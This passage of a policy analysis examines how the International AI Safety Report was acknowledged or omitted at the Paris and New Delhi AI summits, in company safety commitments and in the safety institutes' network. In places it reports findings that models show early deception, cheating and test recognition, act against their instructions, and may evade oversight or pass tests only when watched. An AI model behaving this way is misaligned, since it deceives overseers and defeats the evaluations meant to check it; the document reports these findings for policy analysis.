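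Some participants nevertheless counted the report as part of the summit, although the summit did not produce it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it under "Trust in AI", one of five tracks of preparatory work. The department says this track was meant to improve what Bletchley and Seoul had set up. *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British technology trade association techUK, lists the report's publication first among four main developments, ahead of a $400 million initiative for public-interest AI.

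### How France presented the summit

The French organisers came closest to acknowledging the report in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. They did not name it, but on the page about trust they credited Bletchley with starting an effort to establish "a solid scientific consensus on artificial intelligence". They called this consensus the first of three public goods and wrote that the time had come to work on the other two, open technical solutions and common standards.

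This passage is the best evidence for the host's reasoning. It suggests that the organisers approved of the scientific work but saw it as the previous summits' contribution, to which theirs would add something different. This fits both Chappaz's praise for the report and its absence from the statement. It is an inference, because the organisers never said this was why they left the report out.

In the press kit, the organisers also said the week would "begin with science". They gave the example of a conference at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris with Nobel laureates among the speakers, and again did not mention the report.

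Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, wrote another summit paper, *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, as co-chairs of the working group on AI governance. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations over seven months. In its summary, the paper warns that a frenetic race could lose sight of "the fundamental requirements of safety". It does not name the report. The group also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, based on declarations by the bodies running them. The rapporteurs chose not to publish the review because they could not verify those declarations, so it is impossible to tell whether it mentions the report.

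Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, was openly impatient with talk of danger. The News International quoted her as saying "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks" and adding that there was a "very real opportunity aspect as well". According to Transformer, she had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". In the press kit, she wrote of demystifying AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that banners in the main hall carried the slogan "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

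The slogan was an odd choice for a summit whose statement did not mention the one scientific review that governments had commissioned for these summits. Bouverot's "no evidence" also went further than the review. Bengio had reported new evidence that AI could help with hacking and biological attacks, and he described scientists as uncertain and divided about what would follow. An organiser could fairly have cited the report to tell the audience that experts disagree about the most serious dangers.

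Macron acknowledged serious risks from AI, but different ones from the weapons and loss of control that had occupied ministers in Seoul. His editorial for the press kit named the reliability of information, the protection of rights and unequal access. At the summit he defended regulation, telling delegates "We need these rules for AI to move forward", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In his closing address he also favoured cutting red tape, according to the German broadcaster DW. Stieffatre, reporting for Agence Europe, noted his call for a "framework of trust" that would protect privacy and creativity and prevent the use of AI for mass control.

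JD Vance, the US vice president, rejected the earlier agenda in his speech and left after giving it. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he began, in a recording broadcast in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025). He said he was there to talk about opportunity. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, he told leaders that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

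Macron and Vance disagreed about regulation, but neither had much use for a report on the risks of advanced AI. An account on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". It also notes that the report is long and that a former Chinese ambassador to the UK had suggested "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read").

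### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign. Reuters reported on the day that Washington had not immediately explained the decision, and the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, wrote that it had declined to. People usually cite Vance's speech instead, in which he argued against too much regulation, saying it could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Nothing in these remarks suggests he wanted the statement to say more about safety.

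According to *The Paris Summit*, an analysis by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, the American delegation objected to references to existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity), the environment and a role for the UN. If so, at most one of these objections succeeded, because the signed text mentions both the environment and the UN. It does not mention existential risk, but neither does the draft of 30 January. French drafters may have removed it before then to keep the new Trump administration on board, or may never have included it.

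Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing a text like the leaked one would not be in the new US administration's interest. The article pointed to the text's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability as the obstacle. If that is right, the United States would have refused to sign whether or not the statement mentioned the report.

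The British government did give reasons. A spokesperson told the BBC that it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but found too little "practical clarity on global governance". The text also failed to "sufficiently address harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington and spoke of "ensuring the balance between opportunity and security". Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) used almost the same words in a letter replying to a question in the House of Lords.

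The phrase about national security is the closest either government came to complaining about missing safety content. The report had covered hacking and biological attacks, which are national security questions, so the UK may have wanted similar material in the statement. But its ministers did not say which questions they meant. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. The UK signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so the environmental language was probably not the obstacle.

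Outsiders interpreted the refusal in opposite ways. Campos and Touzet thought it could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed it as a sign of a more pragmatic approach that left room to work closely with the United States. The public record does not show which interpretation was right.

The UK had commissioned the report, housed its secretariat and promoted it less than two weeks earlier, so no other government had a better reason to object to its absence from the statement. But the UK did not mention the report in the reasons it gave in February and again in July.

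### The promise on risk thresholds

At the Seoul summit, governments had also signed a plan to draw up proposals on risk thresholds, ideally before the Paris summit. The signatories included France and India, the co-chairs in Paris.

The Paris statement contains no thresholds, no proposals and no new date. Transformer pointed out these omissions when it published the draft, and governments signed the same safety paragraph the following week. When they "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits, they probably mean the companies' pledges, since the plan for thresholds was the governments' own.

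In the press kit, the organisers expected the summit's results to cover "identifying and controlling the serious risks" that malicious use of AI could cause. This description is narrower than the Seoul plan, which also covered models that evade human oversight. The description also includes no level of risk at which anyone would have to act. Australia's account of the "Trust in AI" track lists the report, the network of safety institutes and the companies' commitments, but not the risk thresholds.

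The ministers in Seoul had described their proposals as an "ambition", so governments broke no formal obligation by arriving in Paris without them. The report also offered a respectable reason for delay, because Bengio had listed the choice of thresholds among the questions on which researchers most needed progress. Governments could have cited him and set a later deadline. That would have given the report a role in a summit decision and given China, which had stayed out of the Seoul plan but signed the Paris statement, a chance to join. Instead, the governments that had made the promise let it lapse without comment.

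### The critics and the organisers' reply

Bengio himself criticized the summit. According to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), he wrote on X that science showed major risks on a time horizon that leaders needed to take much more seriously, and that "The summit missed this opportunity". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for "Greater focus and urgency" given the pace of progress. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI had already called the leaked draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

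The specific complaint that the statement omitted the report came from people who worked on safety. Knott, a computer scientist who attended the summit, remarks in the slides *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* that the statement "doesn't even mention" it. Knott notes that speakers at a workshop on national AI safety institutes called the summit "a wasted opportunity" and thought participants should have heard more about the report. The speakers also wanted companies to present their safety processes for others to criticise. Knott suggests that such reports should be a central focus of future summits.

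The organisers did not answer this complaint directly, and the French government did not respond when Transformer asked about the draft. The organisers argued more generally that earlier summits had been too narrow, and that most of the world cared at least as much about access, jobs, energy and the concentration of the industry. In the press kit, Bouverot said they had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. Only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI. France still planned a half-day security exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity specialists would work through crises involving AI systems.

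Others defended the change on its merits. An article on the website of eTrade for all, a development initiative, called the summit a success that had rebalanced the debate about risk. A writer for Tech Policy Press welcomed the end of the focus on existential risk, calling that focus a distraction from urgent dangers such as AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons, disinformation and offensive hacking. But those dangers are a reason to use the report, which had covered biological attacks, fake content and hacking at length.

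The organisers' case explains why safety took up less of the agenda, but not why the signatories commended two safety summits and listed a conference in Kigali without mentioning the report. Mentioning it would not have committed France to any view about extinction, because the report recorded the disagreement among experts and made no recommendations.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, thought the omission had misled people. In April 2025, Singapore's government gathered researchers, leading companies and representatives of 11 countries to agree on research priorities. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) afterwards that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He was right that they could agree on what to study, but the report that the Paris statement left out had found no agreement on how likely the worst outcomes were.

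## How was the second report received in New Delhi?

The second report had a warmer reception in New Delhi than the first had in Paris, but governments left it out of the New Delhi Declaration. Indian and British ministers welcomed the report on publication, and Bengio discussed it at the summit with a minister from Singapore. Governments probably left it out because India, the host, wanted a text about the summit's own projects, and the Declaration names no document or institution from outside the summit. The United States had declined to back the report two weeks earlier, but nothing on record connects that decision with the Declaration.

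The AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026 and was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. About 600,000 people attended, with delegations from more than 100 countries, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). India organised the preparations into seven working groups, including one on "Safe and Trusted AI" and others on subjects such as skills, energy use and access to AI resources.

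### What ministers said on publication

The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report released the second report on 3 February, 16 days before governments met, and promised that the findings would "inform discussions" at the summit. Its press release includes statements from the host government and the UK.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, picked out three ways of reducing serious failures: evaluating models, setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a particular protection if a model shows a particular ability. He called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and large gaps in evidence that "must be addressed alongside innovation". For India and other developing countries, he tied safety to inclusion and to whether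 institutions were ready. He also claimed "a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts" for India as host.

Vaishnaw endorsed particular ideas from the second report, so his ministry evidently knew what was in it. In Paris, the French minister had praised the first report in general terms.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, was less specific. He said the report gave governments a strong evidence base for "the right decisions", and that trust was crucial to unlocking AI's potential. The Declaration also links trust to AI's benefits, but the idea is too common to trace to the report.

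Bengio spoke more urgently in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published the same day, saying that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The article lists early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's ability to recognise the circumstances it is running in, such as a test).

### Why did the United States decline to back the report?

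Bengio confirmed at the launch that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the report but declined to sign the final one. Its reason for declining is unknown. The US Department of Commerce, which had supplied the American nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, did not respond to a request for comment.

Governments do not approve the report's text, so the refusal only kept the United States off the list of countries backing the panel. Its absence still matters because diplomats value the report partly as common ground, and many of the leading AI developers are American. Bengio said that on the science, "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

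American officials may have objected to something in the report, or the administration may have been withdrawing from international efforts in general. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. According to Singh and colleagues, the United States said at the summit that it strongly disagreed with any mechanism for global AI governance.

But the report does not govern AI, so a government could oppose global rules on AI and still keep its name on the list. American officials had also commented on drafts, and two weeks after the launch their government endorsed the Declaration, a much broader international text. A general dislike of international cooperation does not explain all of this.

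### How the summit discussed the report

Bengio presented the findings at the summit's research symposium, according to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an online summary of the event. The best-documented discussion was an hour-long session on the morning of 20 February, for which Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) provides an automatic transcript.

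Most of the speakers had ties to the report. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former deputy director of the White House science office, had been a senior adviser, as had the moderator, Lee Tiedrich of the University of Maryland. Adam Beaumont directs the UK's AI Security Institute, which provides the report's secretariat. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, was the only minister on the panel. Digital Watch lists no Indian official among the speakers.

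Bengio was asked what had changed most since 2025, and he chose AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. People usually read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may work for hours or days with access to the internet and its user's passwords, so people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. Agents had also begun to interact with one another, and Bengio found the early results "a bit concerning".

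He also asked the public and the media to give up the idea of an "AGI moment", a single point at which AI reaches human level in everything. A system can be weak at many tasks but already dangerous at one, so evaluators need to measure each ability separately. He said they also need to study what goals a system pursues, because some systems had acted against their instructions and training.

Beaumont was watching cybersecurity most closely. Models had improved quickly, even in the previous few weeks, and could help an attacker at many stages of an operation, though his institute had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks. He wanted many more independent evaluators. His institute had published its testing software, Inspect, for others to use.

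Teo said that a small country should care about the safety of the most advanced AI even if it does not build it. Singapore does not make aircraft either, she said, but it could not run a busy airport without caring how others build and maintain them. She also warned that badly aimed rules could give citizens "a false promise" of protection.

She recommended starting the conversation in South-East Asia with the dangers that already worried policymakers, because otherwise it "may feel too theoretical" and lose momentum. She named harmful AI-generated images and cyberattacks. Almost every policymaker she met was upset about the images, and Singapore had passed a law obliging online services to remove them once notified. Yet governments mentioned neither danger in the Declaration, so seeming too theoretical cannot be the only reason the report's subjects were left out.

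Nelson thought the report could give politicians "stronger political spines", because they could point to evidence instead of anecdotes and press coverage. She valued its attention to risks that build up together, such as manipulation, anxiety about jobs and people's loss of control over their own decisions.

Bengio thought a step was missing between the science and the political decision. He suggested that scientists, including economists and other social scientists, could write a paper describing the reasonable policy options and the likely consequences of each, including doing nothing, without recommending one. On unreliable tests, for instance, the paper might compare compulsory incident reports, public money for outside evaluators and no new action. He still thought the ban on recommendations had been a good starting point, and a separate paper on options could leave it in place.

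Reporters noticed the session. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* opened with the warning that governments may be unprepared for machines that can act on their own. The report clearly reached the first level of use, presentation at the event, and more firmly than in Paris, where the best-documented presentations were at side events.

Two other sessions that day dealt with related subjects. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, took part in one of them, "The Role of Science in International AI Governance". The Indian government's one-sentence notice of it, NeGD's *AI Governance Must Be Firmly Rooted in Scientific Evidence and Human Rights*, does not mention the report. Guterres was promoting another scientific body, the new UN panel, which he said the same day would start work towards "science-led governance" (Free Malaysia Today,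 *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI*, 2026).

The other session, "International AI Safety Coordination: What Policymakers Need to Know", closed a series of discussions on safety. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* seems to describe the same event. It again lists Teo, with OECD head Mathias Cormann, Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo and a vice president of the World Bank. Digital India (2026), a government website, summarised the session as a call for developing countries to shape safety standards together instead of accepting other people's rules. None of the dozen notices that Digital India lists for 20 February mentions the report in its summary.

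### What governments agreed in the Declaration

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the Declaration with a list of 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries, but the list has only 90. The endorsers include China, Russia, the United States and the UK. At least 61 of the 90 countries had no nominee on the report's panel, so, as in Paris, they had less reason to ask for the Declaration to mention the report.

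The Declaration has one short passage on each of the seven working groups' subjects. In the passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks" that allow innovation and serve the public interest.

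This is the closest the governments came to the report's subject, and it is vague. "Security" could mean protecting AI systems from attackers, protecting everyone else from attackers who use AI, or both. It would not normally cover a model that escapes human control without anyone intending it. "Potential" leaves open whether there is a problem. The Declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

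Three findings from Bengio (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, show how little of the report's content the passage contains.

| Subject | Finding in the second report | Closest passage in the Declaration | Missing from the Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI matches or exceeds experts on some tests relevant to biological weapons; criminals and state-backed attackers already use it in cyber operations | Understanding "potential security aspects" remains important | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, and any statement that misuse is already happening |
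| Testing | Models more often tell a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable | A shared platform will gather "tools, benchmarks and best practices" | Any doubt about what the tests can show |
| Risk management | Most of it is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have made some practices compulsory | "Industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks are important | Whether voluntary measures are enough |

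Bengio called the current risk management techniques described in the report "improving but insufficient". In the Declaration, governments recognised the importance of voluntary measures but did not assess how well they worked. This is compatible with Bengio's assessment, but readers of the Declaration would not learn that scientists had found a shortfall.

None of the three passages repeats a finding, so the Declaration does not reach the third level of use. It does not reach the second either, because it does not name the report.

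The Declaration also omits the second International AI Safety Report's finding that AI adoption is low across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. India wanted the summit to spread the use of AI, and the Declaration stresses affordable access for all countries. The finding would have supported India's main argument without alarming anyone.

The drafters do not seem to have left out the report only to avoid bad news. They used no statistics and mentioned no earlier summit, UN body or OECD principles, referring only in general to "existing international and other initiatives". All the documents and platforms they named were products of the New Delhi summit, such as a charter on access to AI and a network of scientific institutions. In Paris, the signatories had mentioned many outside bodies and forthcoming events, so the report's absence was more conspicuous there than in New Delhi.

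Mentioning the report would have carried little diplomatic risk. Governments use the neutral phrase "take note" six times in the Declaration and could have used it for the report too. However, India would have had to explain why it named one outside document and not others, such as the UN resolutions on AI. A drafter who wants a short text that 90 countries can accept might well prefer not to name any.

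### The draft of 10 February

A week after the report came out, officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft of the Declaration to the EU's member governments. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), as this draft is titled, is almost the same as the text that governments endorsed. The later changes corrected grammar and spelling, removed a blank for the number of countries and filled in the list of endorsers, but left the passage on secure and trusted AI unchanged.

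The report was therefore already missing from the text nine days before governments met, so an objection in the final days of the talks cannot have removed it. The session of 20 February could not have influenced the text either.

The draft's label, "revised", implies at least one earlier version. India may have left the report out from the start, or a government may have had a reference to it removed before 10 February. Only earlier versions and the comments on them could show which happened.

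### Did the omission win American and British support?

The United States and the UK had both refused to sign the declaration in Paris, but they endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. No source shows that India dropped the report in exchange for American support, although the United States had just declined to back the report.

Other features of the Declaration could explain why the United States endorsed it. It commits governments to almost nothing, and the word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Brookings, suggests that the United States may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal structures for governing AI. A sentence taking note of a scientific report would hardly have created such a structure. American negotiators may still have disliked including one, but there is no evidence that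 anyone proposed it to them.

A government's endorsement of the text reveals little about its opinion of the report, which the text does not mention. The UK had praised the report on 3 February and the United States had refused to back it, yet both endorsed the text.

The British decision is also puzzling because the UK had complained in Paris that the statement did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". The New Delhi governments wrote about security in general terms and did not say what those questions were. Singh and colleagues credit India with finding common ground between countries with different approaches to AI, and note the new emphasis on security. This may have helped persuade the UK, though the Declaration hardly meets the substance of its earlier complaint.

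### The Trusted AI Commons and the guidance note

The working group on Safe and Trusted AI produced two papers of its own, a "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons" and a "Guidance Note on AI Governance". Both are among the 12 entries in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of the summit's results, which also includes a separate set of company commitments.

The Trusted AI Commons is a planned online library of resources for testing AI systems and making them safer. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy research centre, describes a collection of benchmarks, auditing tools, and methods for reducing bias and for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Any country could use them within its own rules. A government in Nigeria or Tanzania, for example, could use the benchmarks to check whether an AI system it wanted to buy treats people fairly.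 India would host a small secretariat, and a steering group would meet informally twice a year.

Singh and colleagues write that the working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons". If this was the same project, its name no longer included "safety" when governments recognised it in the Declaration.

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the working group with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. In June he described its work in a podcast with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). He said that companies had no seats in the group, though Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea of the Commons. Governments had not promised enough money for the Commons to develop new tools, so it would begin by collecting existing ones. The Commons had not yet opened four months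 after the summit.

In the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co Chairs* (2026), the heads of the Global Partnership on AI said they would contribute to the Commons and call for more open-source tools for the OECD's own catalogue.

The guidance note lists issues that any national AI policy should consider. Ravindran said it covers both regulation and "enablement", such as training people and providing computing power. The group kept it general on purpose. He said almost none of the note's supporters would have endorsed it if it had told countries what to do.

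Accounts differ on who endorsed which paper. Singh and Ravindran say that 22 countries endorsed the guidance note. CPPR says that the Commons was endorsed by UNICEF and 22 countries, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK, but not the United States. Both accounts could be right if the same governments endorsed both papers. Either way, 22 is less than a quarter of the number that endorsed the Declaration.

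There is no sign that the report influenced either paper. Neither Ravindran nor CPPR mentions the report when describing the papers, though the papers themselves may cite it. Ravindran said the guidance note began from a base document that borrowed principles from India's AI governance guidelines. He had led the committee that drafted those guidelines.

The Commons responds to a need that Beaumont and Teo both raised in the session on the report, for more people to have access to testing tools. CPPR quotes the framework's explanation that countries broadly agree on principles but have unequal access to resources, technical support and institutions. Bengio had described a different problem, that the tests are becoming less reliable. A shared library would help a country that has no tests, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a shared benchmark as easily as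 a private one.

### Ravindran's defence of the summit

Ravindran rejected the complaint that India had abandoned safety. He said an exclusive focus on safety "might have been a little counterproductive" at the first summit in the Global South, where hundreds of millions of people could gain better health care, schooling and public services from AI. He thought opening with a "0.0001 percent existential risk" was the wrong way to frame the conversation. The number seems to have been rhetorical, since earlier editions of the report had recorded wide disagreement among experts about the worst outcomes.

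He also defined safety broadly. He preferred to speak of trust, because he thought a system should be safe and people should be able to see that it is. He counted job losses as a safety question, because he did not think AI was ready to act independently in place of people. He thought emotional dependence on AI was the most neglected danger, and he argued that researchers should be able to study it without having to deal with existential risk first.

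To show that the summit had taken safety seriously, Ravindran gave a personal estimate that more than 60 per cent of its events had dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". A session on cheaper computing power could count towards that total but would have little to do with the risks in the report. The podcast's written introduction leaves out access and describes these as events on "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", which makes the figure sound more impressive.

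His case about priorities is stronger. A hospital that uses AI in a language its developers barely tested has a safety problem now, and a government that can't test the system can't protect the patients. The programme also included discussions on safety coordination. But his argument is about where a summit should begin, and it doesn't require leaving evidence about severe risks out of the agreed text. Vaishnaw had combined the two in February, when he asked governments to close the gaps in risk management alongside innovation.

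By June, Ravindran himself thought the most advanced models had become more capable. Singh asked him about new models that could find weaknesses in software and exploit them in several steps without help. He said people had not really expected this. He called it alarming "if we are complacent", but not catastrophic, because defenders could use the same models to repair their systems. He worried that India depended on other countries for the most capable models. Bengio and Beaumont had both warned in New Delhi about AI systems becoming more autonomous, and Beaumont had specifically mentioned the effect on cyberattacks.

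At the end of the podcast, Singh asked which paper or report on AI safety everybody should read. Ravindran named the International AI Safety Report, "particularly the previous version", and added that he disagreed with many things in the current one. The conversation moved on before he explained. Singh mentioned Ravindran's involvement in the "State of the Science" report, as the project was originally called.

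His preference may stem from the narrower scope of the 2026 edition, which leaves out bias and privacy, two topics that matter a good deal to someone concerned with AI in public services. Ravindran had also just named "existential risk" as one of the two most overused terms in the field. But he said he disagreed with things in the report, which suggests that he objected to some of its claims and not only to Bengio's omission of those topics.

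## Did company commitments and the safety institutes' network use the report?

There is little sign that companies based their summit commitments on the report, or that governments' AI safety institutes based their joint work on it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues do describe the safety documents that companies published after the Seoul summit, but they do not check whether each company kept its commitments.

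### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

The UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit. More than half of the 16 companies were American, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, but the UK government noted that others came from China and the United Arab Emirates.

Their main promise was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the time of the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the steps that each company agreed to take:

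1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them.
3. Describe the safeguards that would keep the risk within those thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards are good enough, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.

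Bengio and colleagues give stronger security, restricted release and real-time monitoring as examples of safeguards for a model that could help a novice make and use a biological weapon.

The companies' commitments do not mention the interim report, which had come out four days earlier, in the text held by AGORA. AGORA warns that its copies may lack footnotes, so a footnote could cite the report. The closest the companies came was two general remarks about science. They reserved the right to change their approaches because of "the evolving state of the science", and they promised to take account of science on identifying, assessing and reducing risk. A company could keep that promise by using the report or its own research.

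The idea of a safety framework is also older than the report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced it in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September, two months before governments at Bletchley commissioned the report. A few of the 16 companies in the Seoul commitments already had such frameworks, and the commitments extended the practice to the rest. The interim report described the same practice. The commitments do not reach even the second level of use, because they do not name the report.

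Bengio called the company commitments "an important step forward" but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them, according to Tech Monitor. This was his own opinion, not a finding of the report.

### Which companies published a framework?

Four more developers (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled early that year, shows that 11 of the 20 had published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. The other seven had not published one: Nvidia, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, the three Chinese signatories, and Mistral AI, the only signatory from the summit's host country.

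Nvidia also had a framework by March, which brought the total to 12. A later version of METR's list still showed no framework for the other six.

The companies had promised more than to publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 companies against the commitments they had signed and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the best grade, a B-minus, and found the risk thresholds vague across all the companies. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarised the same exercise more generously than the grades suggest, saying that six firms had "fully met the commitments".

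METR's March comparison shows where the 12 frameworks lacked substance. The left column of this table matches each Seoul promise to the closest element METR looked for.

| Promise in Seoul | Element in METR's comparison | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks at several stages | Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Capability thresholds | 9 |
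| Do not deploy if safeguards fall short | Conditions for halting deployment | 8 |
| Do not develop if safeguards fall short | Conditions for halting development | 7 |
| Assign responsibility for the work | Accountability | 10 |

Only six companies had conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. A gap in the table does not necessarily mean that a company broke its commitment, because signatories could define thresholds by estimates of risk or other factors instead of capabilities. Nvidia, for example, uses risk scores.

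A stricter assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), came at the end of the year and scored 12 frameworks. The median score was about 18 per cent, while a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54 per cent. The assessment also found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them, which is a more basic problem than a low score.

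Governments in Paris signed a statement that "noted" the voluntary commitments, on the deadline or the day after, without asking which companies had met them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought the summit's emphasis on AI's benefits raised questions about the future of the commitments' goals. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the commitments, has a change log that lists only its first publication and the addition of new signatories, with no entry on whether companies had kept their commitments.

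### What companies promised in New Delhi

The companies' commitments in New Delhi covered different subjects. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments as two voluntary agreements, which the Indian government announced and leading AI companies endorsed.

Under the first commitment, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems. India's technology ministry wanted this to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Under the second, companies will do more to test their systems in different languages and cultural settings. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that companies can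 choose their own tools and methods of evaluation. This makes the commitments easier to sign, but companies could end up publishing usage figures that can't be compared.

It is unclear exactly who signed. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names four Indian participants (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket) and calls the others "global frontier AI firms". There is no record of a company refusing, but a refusal would be hard to spot without a full list of signatories.

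The first promise overlaps with the report. Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers need more data on how people use AI models in real life, and they devoted a section to AI's effects on the labour market. But they wanted the data partly to learn how well safeguards work for different groups of users. Aggregated figures could show, for example, that a tenth of conversations in a country are about programming, but they would probably not show that three people had tried to get help with a pathogen, or whether the model had refused.

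The second promise also addresses a weakness in testing and a safety problem, since safeguards that work in English may fail in another language. Bengio and colleagues asked for more research on how risks vary across Asia, Africa and Latin America. But their main worry about tests was that models can recognise them, and a model could do that as easily in Hindi as in English.

Neither promise covers biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The Seoul commitments already covered these risks and still applied to the companies that had signed them, so India had some reason to choose other subjects. But India could have asked the companies to report on their Seoul promises, several of which were a year overdue.

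The report was probably not the source of either commitment. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) credit the language promise to years of research and advocacy. They describe the promise as the first of its kind, though not binding. The change of subject also fits the summits' broader shift, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces from existential risk at Bletchley to "real-world impact" in New Delhi.

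### The network of safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, was a good candidate to put the report to practical use. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) calls the Seoul Statement of Intent the network's founding document. In that statement, leaders named the report as an example of the shared science they meant to use.

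Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Kenya joined although it was not a party to the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy were parties but were not among the network's founders. In the opening of its mission statement, the network says it is "affirming and building on" the Statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The opening does not mention the report, so its link to the report is indirect.

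The network's members presented the results of their first joint testing exercise at its launch, less than three months before the Paris summit. The meeting also brought more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024). The interim report had covered fake content, but governments had many other reasons to worry about it.

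Just over a year later, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they confirmed that it would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. British minister Kanishka Narayan said the network's mission was "to make trust the foundation of progress".

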